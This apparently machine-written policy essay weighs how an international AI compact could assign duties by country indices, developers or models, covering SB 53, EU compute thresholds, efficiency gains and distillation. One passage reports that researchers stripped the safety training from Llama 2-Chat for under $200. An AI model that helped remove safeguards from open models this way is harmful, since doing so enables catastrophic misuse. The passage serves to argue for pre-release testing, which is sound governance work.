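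Developers decide how much computing power to use, which safeguards to add and whether to release the model, and they have the records that an inspector would want. Their duties can begin before there is any model to grade, for instance when a company plans a large training run, and can include protecting the trained parameters from theft. But companies merge, split up and move abroad, and a developer may have one dangerous model and twenty harmless ones.

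Grading models attaches the heavier duties to the more dangerous models. Stauffacher calls this a principle of neutrality: "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them". This approach spares rivals an argument over status and would also cover a dangerous model from a country that nobody had thought to list.

A compact that grades models would still need governments to enforce it, since a model can't keep a promise or pay a fine. Only a government can force a developer to open its records or computers so that others can find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, and only a government can stop a developer that won't cooperate. A rule that is neutral on paper would therefore depend on the United States to supervise American companies and on China to supervise Chinese ones, and each would suspect the other of enforcing it leniently at home.

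These objections are good reasons not to rely on models alone, but an AI compact could still use models to decide when the heavier duties apply. It could work like the Basel rules, in which a score triggers a duty, the bank carries it out and its government enforces it.

### Could a compact borrow an existing country index?

Negotiators who wanted to grade countries would probably be tempted to use existing indices, since the IAEA's members never agreed on a formula of their own. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool comes closest to measuring AI development capacity.

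The 2024 edition of *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) scored 36 countries on 42 indicators. For each indicator, the country with the highest figure gets 100, the one with the lowest gets 0, and the others fall in between in proportion. A weighted average of the indicators gives a score for each of eight "pillars", and a weighted average of the pillars gives the total.

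| Pillar | Weight | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 22.9% | Private investment, new companies, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers, chip exports, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | National AI strategy, AI laws passed |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Conference submissions on topics such as fairness |
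| Education | 5.7% | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Volume and tone of social media posts |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of men and women among AI workers |

Each indicator's share of the final score is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. Notable models have 9 of the 70 weight points in the research pillar, or 12.9%, and the pillar makes up 28.6% of the final score, so notable models count for about 3.7% of it. Internet speed counts for very slightly more. Having a national AI strategy, which is a yes-or-no indicator, counts for 4.4%. In the 2023 results, the gap between the United Arab Emirates in fifth place and Japan in ninth was less than 4.4 points.

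The tool is meant to measure how lively a country's AI scene is, so it would be a strange basis for deciding who has to test frontier models. Its weights also depend partly on which data exist. Four senior staff members each proposed weights, and the team used the median. They gave lower weights to pillars with patchy data, including some they considered important. The infrastructure pillar has no figures for data centres, and its measure of computing capacity comes from a public list of supercomputers, which leaves out many private AI clusters. If a country's figure for an indicator is missing, the team normally fills in the median, so a state that reports nothing gets a middling score.

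Stanford's newer edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), was released in November 2025 with data up to 2024. It has 23 scored indicators in seven pillars, according to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* reports scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the United Kingdom. The next update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

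The revision also changed earlier rankings. In the 2024 edition, the United Kingdom came third for 2023 and India fourth. The newer edition puts them sixth and seventh for the same year. If a compact had reserved its second tier for countries in third to fifth place, both would have dropped out of it because researchers had revised the ranking. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in weights can move countries in the middle of the table a long way, because scores there are close together.

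The top of the table is much steadier. Stanford's Innovation Index, the sub-score most relevant to building AI, leaves out investment, law and public opinion. The United States scored 79.20 on it for 2023, China 53.08 and fourth-placed Japan only 16.96. But even the top depends on whether the figures are totals or per person. Per person, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. A compact that assigned duties by the per-person ranking would give Luxembourg the heaviest ones for frontier AI, which nobody is proposing.

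China has its own index, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China produces with Peking University. It scores 46 countries on 41 indicators of infrastructure, resources, research, industry and international cooperation. In the July 2026 results, reported by the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), the United States scored 78.44 points and China 60.49. Stanford's score for the United States is almost identical, but its score for China is more than 23 points lower.

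In the Chinese index, the American lead is 17.95 points, down from 22.02 two years earlier. In Stanford's figures, it is about 30 points in the older edition and 42 in the newer one. The scales, years and methods differ, so these numbers don't show that either team is wrong. But they suggest that Washington and Beijing would each come to the talks with a respectable index and a different estimate of the gap between them.

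The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies, but none of its indicators measures AI chips, training compute or frontier models. The index is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each dimension is a simple average of its own indicators, so an indicator has more weight when its dimension has fewer of them. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators, so fixed telephone lines count for 2.5% of the total. Innovation has six, so research papers and patents on frontier technologies count for about 4.2%. Regulation has two, so survey answers about how well the law adapts to digital business count for 12.5%.

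The IMF says its index focuses on readiness to adopt AI "rather than on invention leadership", and advises against using it for rankings because many indicators rely on people's perceptions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and use data up to 2023. Singapore got 0.80, Denmark 0.78, the United States 0.77, China 0.63 and India 0.49, according to NDTV's *International Monetary Fund maps 174 countries artificial intelligence readiness*. China came 31st and India 72nd. Researchers writing for the World Bank put the scores to better use by looking for countries that are readier for AI than the sophistication of their economies would predict.

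Oxford Insights measures whether governments can use AI for the public's benefit. Its 2025 index has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions under six pillars, according to the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. The pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The 2024 edition had three equally weighted pillars, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*.

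*Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that China came sixth in the 2025 index with a score of 75.55, followed by Singapore and South Korea. Only the United States produces more notable models than China, so at least four of the five governments ahead of China have far less capacity to build models. Egypt ranked 51st overall but scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, as did the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia, according to *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* (Middle East AI News). Egypt may well deserve that score for its planning, but it has no frontier developer for a plan to cover.

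The AGILE Index, which a team led by the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi started in 2023, comes closest to measuring regulation. Its 2025 edition covers 40 countries, with 43 indicators in 17 dimensions under four pillars. The pillars are a country's level of AI development, the environment in which it governs AI, its governance instruments and their effectiveness. The team's guiding idea is that governance should keep pace with development.

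That idea would suit a compact better than a league table, since it identifies countries where AI development has outpaced regulation. A combined score for development and governance hides this gap, because a country with strong developers and weak rules can get the same total as one with weak developers and strong rules. The World Internet Conference report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh takes its incident figures from the index's 2025 analysis, which shows documented AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Some of that increase presumably comes from wider use and more press coverage, so grading countries on incident counts would be unwise.

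China's position in four of these indices shows how much depends on the choice:

| Index | What it mainly measures | China's place | China's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese innovation index, 2026 | Building, with some use | 2nd of 46 | 60.49 out of 100 |
| Stanford, 2025 edition | Building, mixed with policy and opinion | 2nd of 36 | 36.95 out of 100 |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | Use by governments | 6th of 195 | 75.55 out of 100 |
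| IMF, 2023 data | Readiness to adopt | 31st of 174 | 0.63 out of 1 |

### How the weights decide the tiers

The problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the data. Suppose a compact scores countries on compute, talent and governance, and puts every country with at least 60 points in the tier with heavier obligations.

| | Compute | Talent | Governance | Score with equal weights | Score with half the weight on compute |
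|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 40 | 56.7 | 65 |
| Country B | 40 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 55 |

With equal weights, B is in the heavier tier and A is not. If compute gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, A scores 45 + 10 + 10 = 65 and B scores 20 + 17.5 + 17.5 = 55, so they swap places. A smaller change would be enough, since B is in the tier as long as compute has no more than a third of the weight, and A is in it once compute has at least 40%. Between those values, neither country is in the tier. Which country has the heavier duties would therefore depend on a few percentage points of weight, and no experiment could settle the right value.

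Combining the ability to build AI and the ability to regulate it in one score also has a perverse result for B. With equal weights, B gets heavier duties partly because it governs AI well. Averaging only the other two scores gives A 65 and B 55. Leaving out governance seems right for duties about frontier models, because a good regulator doesn't make a country's models more dangerous.

But averaging compute and talent overstates a country's capacity if capacity depends on the scarcest input, as Stauffacher's account of the "full stack" implies. Each country should then get its lowest score, which is 40 for both, so neither would belong in the heavier tier. Country A has many machines but few people who could train a frontier model on them, unless a foreign company brings its own staff.

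Researchers can test how sensitive a ranking is to such choices. The IMF checked its simple averages against principal component analysis, a statistical technique that derives weights from how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the use of simple averages, but it doesn't establish that the weights match a country's ability to create danger, because the indicators don't measure danger.

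### Grading developers: California's SB 53

California grades developers instead. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies two tests in sequence rather than combining measures into a single score. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

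| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model when releasing it | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
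| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Yes |

A company that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year has all six duties. One that has trained a similar model but earns $80 million a year has three. One that earns $50 billion a year but has never used more than 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model has none.

SB 53's two tests match the two reasons for unequal duties, since compute stands in for the risk a developer creates and revenue for its means to comply. The law applies them separately, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other, as it could in an index. A rich company with only small models has no duties under the law, while a poorer one with a frontier model still has the basic duties. California therefore didn't have to decide how much revenue should count as equal to a given amount of compute.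 An international compact could copy that structure even if it chose different thresholds.

Revenue is the weaker half of California's test. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would escape the fuller duties, although it could easily afford them. Government laboratories have no revenue in the ordinary sense, which matters little for California but would be a problem for a compact meant to cover state-backed developers. Spending on computing power would probably be a better measure of means, though it is easier to hide.

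SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier frontier-model bill that Druzin and colleagues also discuss. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law could also face a federal challenge. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a federal law to override many of them.

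The law's definitions don't mention nationality, so a Chinese company and a Californian one would qualify in the same way. This is roughly the neutrality that Stauffacher wants, but California can't inspect companies in Hangzhou. Its influence over foreign developers depends on whether they have staff, assets or customers in the state that they want to keep.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model in the United Arab Emirates, in a data centre with 2% of the world's AI computing power. On the Basel method, the UAE would get 200 points for this one site, well above the banks' cutoff of 130, if computing power counted towards the host state. It would get none if computing power counted towards the owner's home state.

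Neither answer is satisfactory, because the two governments have different powers. The US government can order the company to hand over its test results, but can't send inspectors into the building without Emirati consent. The UAE can inspect the building and cut off its electricity, but it can't easily tell from the meters whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Its leverage also may not last, because the company can copy the finished model to another country within hours.

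The host also takes on risks. During the hostilities of June 2026, according to Stauffacher, attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military operations. The outages spread to banks, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A host state could reasonably ask what a foreign company is doing with its machines, even if the company's home government supervises it properly.

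A state can host a great deal of computing power without having a frontier developer, and Country A is close to this position. An index that emphasised compute would put such a state in the heavier tier, where it would have to test models that nobody there has built, using specialists it doesn't have. Grading developers instead would leave the state with no duties, because no company based there would qualify, and the data centre where training happens could go unsupervised.

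A state that hosts data centres can regulate the companies that operate them. It could make them register large clusters, check who is renting them, and report any training run above an agreed size. This wouldn't cost much, since operators already have to know their customers to bill them. But tenants could lie about what they were running, so the developer's home state would still have to check what the developer reports.

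Open-weight models are harder to grade. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its parameters, and a small firm in Kenya then fine-tunes it, or trains it a bit further, on the firm's own data. If the firm uses 10^22 operations, it adds 0.005% to the computation used in the original training. Kenya would be in the lightest tier of any country index, and the firm would be far below SB 53's thresholds. Grading the model doesn't settle the matter unless the compact specifies whether an altered copy is a new model.

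A compact will often have to deal with people who adapt open models. Chinese open models now have more downloads and more derivatives than American ones, according to 科技日报. Most of those derivatives are probably harmless, and many are what poorer countries need. Stauffacher argues that adapting open models to local languages, legal systems, agriculture and health brings most of the development benefit at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. A rule that treated everyone who adapts an open model as a frontier developer would remove much of that benefit.

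Small modifications can still be dangerous. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter open model, for less than $200. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold sensibly spares firms that make ordinary adaptations, but a change like the one to Llama 2-Chat would fall far below it.

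The original developer is therefore the only party that can do much at reasonable cost, and it has to act before release, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Its tests should cover what the model can do after somebody has fine-tuned it to be dangerous. The firm in Kenya should have much narrower duties: to leave safeguards against catastrophic misuse in place, add no dangerous abilities, and report serious incidents.

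### A layered answer

A compact should use countries, developers and models for different purposes, because no single unit covers every case. A model can't have obligations, but its abilities or training compute can determine when the heavier duties begin.

| Layer | Role | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Triggers the heavier duties when it crosses an agreed line | The danger comes from what the model can do |
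| Developer | Tests and secures the model, reports incidents, and delays release if the tests go badly | It makes the decisions and has the evidence |
| Home state | Puts those duties into law, checks compliance, and answers to other members if it fails to | It can compel the company and its managers |
| Host state | Registers large clusters, makes operators identify their customers, and can halt a training run | It controls the building and the power supply |

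In the Gulf case, the American company would notify both governments before starting a run above the threshold. The data centre's operator would confirm the size of the run to the UAE, and the US government would review the company's tests. The two governments could then compare information, and because their sources differ, the company would find it harder to deceive them than to deceive a single regulator.

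This arrangement wouldn't need a general ranking of countries. The United States and China would have heavy duties because they are home to frontier developers and host most of the computing power. Norway would have few duties unless a company built a large cluster there. A state with neither developers nor clusters would mainly have to pass on incident reports and act against anyone on its territory who removed the safeguards from a powerful open model. If it later became home to a frontier developer, its duties would grow at once, without a vote on its status.

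The IMF's and Oxford Insights' data are more relevant to deciding who gets money, training and extra time, since a government that can't deliver ordinary public services online will struggle to set up an AI regulator. Even so, particular indicators, such as government effectiveness, would be a better guide than a total that includes telephone lines.

The compact would have to define a developer's home country, because a company can register in one country, keep its headquarters in another and employ most of its researchers in a third. Bank supervisors look at the whole corporate group, and the same approach would probably work for AI companies with a clear parent. It would work less well for joint ventures or loose groups of volunteers who train a model. Another difficulty is that a developer could spread a training run over clusters in five countries, each cluster too small for its host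 country to register.

The home and host states may also disagree. The UAE might want to see the results of tests for dangerous abilities before allowing a run to continue, and the US government might refuse on security grounds. The host would have little real power to halt a run if the home state made the final decision, but letting the host decide would allow a small state to delay a superpower's most valuable project. One compromise would be to let either state pause a run for a fixed number of days while an outside panel reviewed the evidence. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to agree to that for a military model, which the government may both develop and supervise.

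The most serious gap would arise if a home state didn't join. If the United States stayed out, host states and large markets could still impose conditions on American companies abroad. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, where no other government could inspect it, however the compact divided the duties.

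## Can training compute decide who carries the heaviest duties?

The layered arrangement depends on a clear threshold, and most proposals so far set it by training compute, which is only a proxy for danger. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is useful if the models above it are much more dangerous than the models below it. That was a reasonable assumption a few years ago, but figures that AI companies published in late 2026 make it harder to defend.

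### Why negotiators like compute

A developer has to reserve chips before a training run starts, so it has to decide roughly how large the run will be in advance. A regulator can therefore know weeks or months ahead that a model will cross the compute threshold, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists.

The hardware is also hard to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100,000 chips for about a month, and a site with that many chips needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity. Only a few companies make suitable chips, so governments can trace many of them from the factory.

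Finally, few organisations can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. That is too expensive for nearly every university and for most governments' research budgets.

### How to estimate it

A "dense" model uses all its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on every piece of text. For such models the usual approximation is:

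**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had almost exactly these parameter and token counts.

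An inspector can check the answer against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their sustained speed and the length of the run. Under the same assumptions, training this model takes 25 million chip-hours, or about 65 days on 16,000 chips. If the data centre's records showed twice that, the developer would need to explain the difference.

Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula counts only the active ones. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, needs 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is an eighth of the dense model's total, although the mixture-of-experts model has two and a half times as many parameters.

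Training compute totals depend partly on the precision of the calculations. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones, which are faster. In a comment on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the speed difference at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with usually two times on older chips. Two developers could therefore run identical machines for the same month and report totals that differ by a factor of four. A treaty would need a rule for converting between 8-bit and 16-bit totals, which no proposal so far includes.

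### Europe's line and the higher one

The European Union's AI Act has the best-developed procedure. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

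The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, data, test results and number of users. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve. The threshold therefore determines who has to argue for a different classification, but the Commission can still exempt a model above it or designate one below it.

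Stauffacher and the Strategic Foresight Group want a higher international threshold, of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Stauffacher points out that this is one to two orders of magnitude above the EU's threshold, and at or above the 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded. The threshold is deliberately high so that a treaty would cover only the most advanced models, bind few companies, and leave most national AI policy alone.

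Several governments have arrived near the lower end of that range. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards committee's framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress as all using reference points around 10^26. This is evidence that negotiators could agree on a number. But South Korea also considers capability and social impact, so the number matters less there than it would in a threshold based on compute alone.

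The two ends of the range have very different effects:

| Line | Where it appears | Models known to be above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | More than 30 by June 2025, mostly American, with some Chinese and French |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and the lower end of the proposed range | Several, and the largest are all American |
| 10^27 FLOP | Upper end of the proposed range | None |

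The first row is a count by the research group Epoch AI, and the total must be considerably higher now. The best guide to the other two rows is a December 2026 chart of Epoch's data by Our World in Data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the next six models also come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. A compact with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would therefore begin with no country in its top tier, while a threshold just below the seventh model's estimate would put only the United States there.

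An exact count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would be false precision, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. China's position is particularly unclear, since a model without an estimate could be above or below the threshold.

### What falling costs do to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

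**capability = k × log(compute) + b**

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

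That central estimate is shaky. The Llama 3.1 family on its own implies a twentyfold yearly gain, which Ho and colleagues distrust without having found a reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold. An older estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, is about threefold. For a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today, the differences compound quickly:

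| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 20 times | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

At the central rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, which is below even Europe's line. The hardware advantage would shrink too, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish the smaller run in 80 days, compared with about eight years for the larger one. Thousands of companies and universities could rent a cluster that size, and it would be far easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also estimates that operations per dollar increase by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so at the central rate the price of a given capability would fall almost eightfold each year.

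Small developers may not benefit quite this much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, a rate measured on the largest models will overstate how fast their abilities become available to someone with 1,000 chips. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every scale in their formula because they lacked the data to test anything else.

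But their data stop in 2025, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger runs could account for some of that, and the figures come from one company's own code, so they don't give a new efficiency rate. But they do make it risky to use the old rate to set a treaty threshold for several years.

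### What a line at 10^26 would have missed in 2026

The evidence hardest to reconcile with a high threshold comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, many took considerably less, and Anthropic has confirmed that its totals include the later stages of training.

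A compact that graded each model against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have missed most of the year's releases from one of the world's leading developers. Suppose one of those models took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At sixfold yearly efficiency gains, a developer using the methods of a year earlier would have needed 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP to match it, well above the threshold. Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered this model, which used eight times that amount. It would also cover any other Claude model above 10^25 FLOP, though Kaplan's statement gives no lower bound on the compute those models used.

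A rule that assessed developers rather than individual models would have missed less. California's SB 53 covers a company once it has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, and "most" is consistent with the possibility that Anthropic may have done so. But the law's requirement to publish basic facts about each new frontier model would still not apply to a model below that threshold, however capable it was.

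Nesov thinks that Anthropic's strongest public models, Fable and Mythos, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered the models that most needed testing and missed mainly less capable ones. But some of the models it missed advanced the frontier when they came out, and a treaty should presumably have covered those on the day of release.

backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov's reply is that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's methods are three times as efficient, someone would still need 10^26 to reproduce it. That is a reasonable answer for 2026. It would not hold for long, since another year at the sixfold rate would bring the figure down to 1.7 × 10^25.

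Outsiders had expected much larger numbers. In March 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nesov initially guessed that the original Claude Opus 4 run used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but has since lowered that figure. Outside estimates can evidently be off by a factor of several, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. A compact would need developers' own figures and a way to catch false ones.

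### Compute that the usual count leaves out

The formula of six operations per parameter per token describes pretraining. Leading developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This can make a model much more capable with little additional compute. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on them all. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so the total is 8 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 9% of the original run.

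Kaplan's figures suggest how much difference training after pretraining can make. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. The three similar models differ mainly in what OpenAI did after pretraining. SB 53 counts compute from reinforcement learning towards its threshold, as a compact should, but the threshold could still miss a large gain in capability from a small amount of added compute.

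The same figures count against replacing compute with pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, which reflects better methods as well as bigger runs. But a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so a treaty body could not compare an American developer's loss with a Chinese developer's until both used the same test text.

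**Compute used to answer questions** comes after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. Many models now work through a problem at length before they reply, and working longer usually gives better answers. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 worked this way. Each answer uses very little compute compared with training. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens about a hard question, it uses 8 × 10^16 FLOP, so it would take 450 million such answers to match the training run.

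A model's abilities partly depend on how much computation its users can pay for. A developer might test a model with an hour of computation per problem and find it harmless, but a wealthy customer might then give it a month. The model's training compute, and therefore its tier, would be the same in both cases.

A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called **distillation**. The small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities without repeating its training. Say a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens written by a model with a trillion active parameters:

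| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Writing the text with the large model | 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The small model is above the EU's line only if the compute used to write its training text counts along with its own training. The AI Act's preamble rightly includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, but a company that buys the text from a competitor often can't work out how much compute went into writing it, because competitors rarely publish their models' sizes. A few hundred thousand well-chosen answers can also be enough to teach a model a specific skill, and generating them takes almost no compute. Ho and colleagues similarly left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the final training run reveals too little about where the models' ability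 came from.

### A falling threshold

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to keep covering that level.

Lowering the threshold brings in very different organisations. Apertus, an open model from two Swiss universities, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Stauffacher cites it as the kind of public good that development banks should fund. If the universities repeated a run of that size in two years, it would be more than twice the lowered threshold, and they would have the same duties as OpenAI. Those duties might be justified, since on the same assumptions the new model would be as capable as one that takes 2.3 × 10^26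 FLOP to train today.

Whether the threshold should fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. Help with making a pathogen is about as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026, because vaccines and hospitals don't improve sixfold a year, so a falling threshold makes sense for this kind of risk. Cyberattacks are different, at least in part, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the same weaknesses first. The danger there comes more from being ahead of everyone else, so the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Our World in Data puts the growth in compute for notable models at about 4.3 times a year, which would raise a 10^26 threshold to 1.8 × 10^27 after two years. By then the rising threshold would be more than 600 times the falling one.

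The case for a falling threshold is stronger in a compact about catastrophic misuse. But a fixed schedule would be unwise, because threefold and twentyfold yearly gains lead to thresholds 44 times apart after two years. Stauffacher's suggestion of regular review by the UN's scientific panel is more sensible, as long as the panel can change the threshold itself. If every reduction needed the consent of all members, the states about to enter the heavier tier would have an incentive to block it.

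### A developer's total compute

Another option is to add up all the compute a developer uses in a year. A final training run comes after a long series of experiments, and a company can lower the count for any one model by doing more of the work outside that model's final run. It is harder for the company to reduce its yearly total without falling behind competitors. The cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for a dozen runs of 10^26 operations or several thousand smaller experiments.

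The two measures give different results for Anthropic. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Any sensible threshold for total compute would include Anthropic, although most of its models this year would have fallen below a 10^26 training threshold.

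There is also some reason to think that research compute drives progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this model, doubling a company's research compute with the same staff would speed up its progress by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that researchers need machines to test their ideas.

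SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would define a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff, and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that such a developer would have to limit the share of its compute that goes to frontier research and wait a set period before using a new model to automate that research. The spending test can cover well-funded start-ups with few customers, which SB 53's revenue test exempts.

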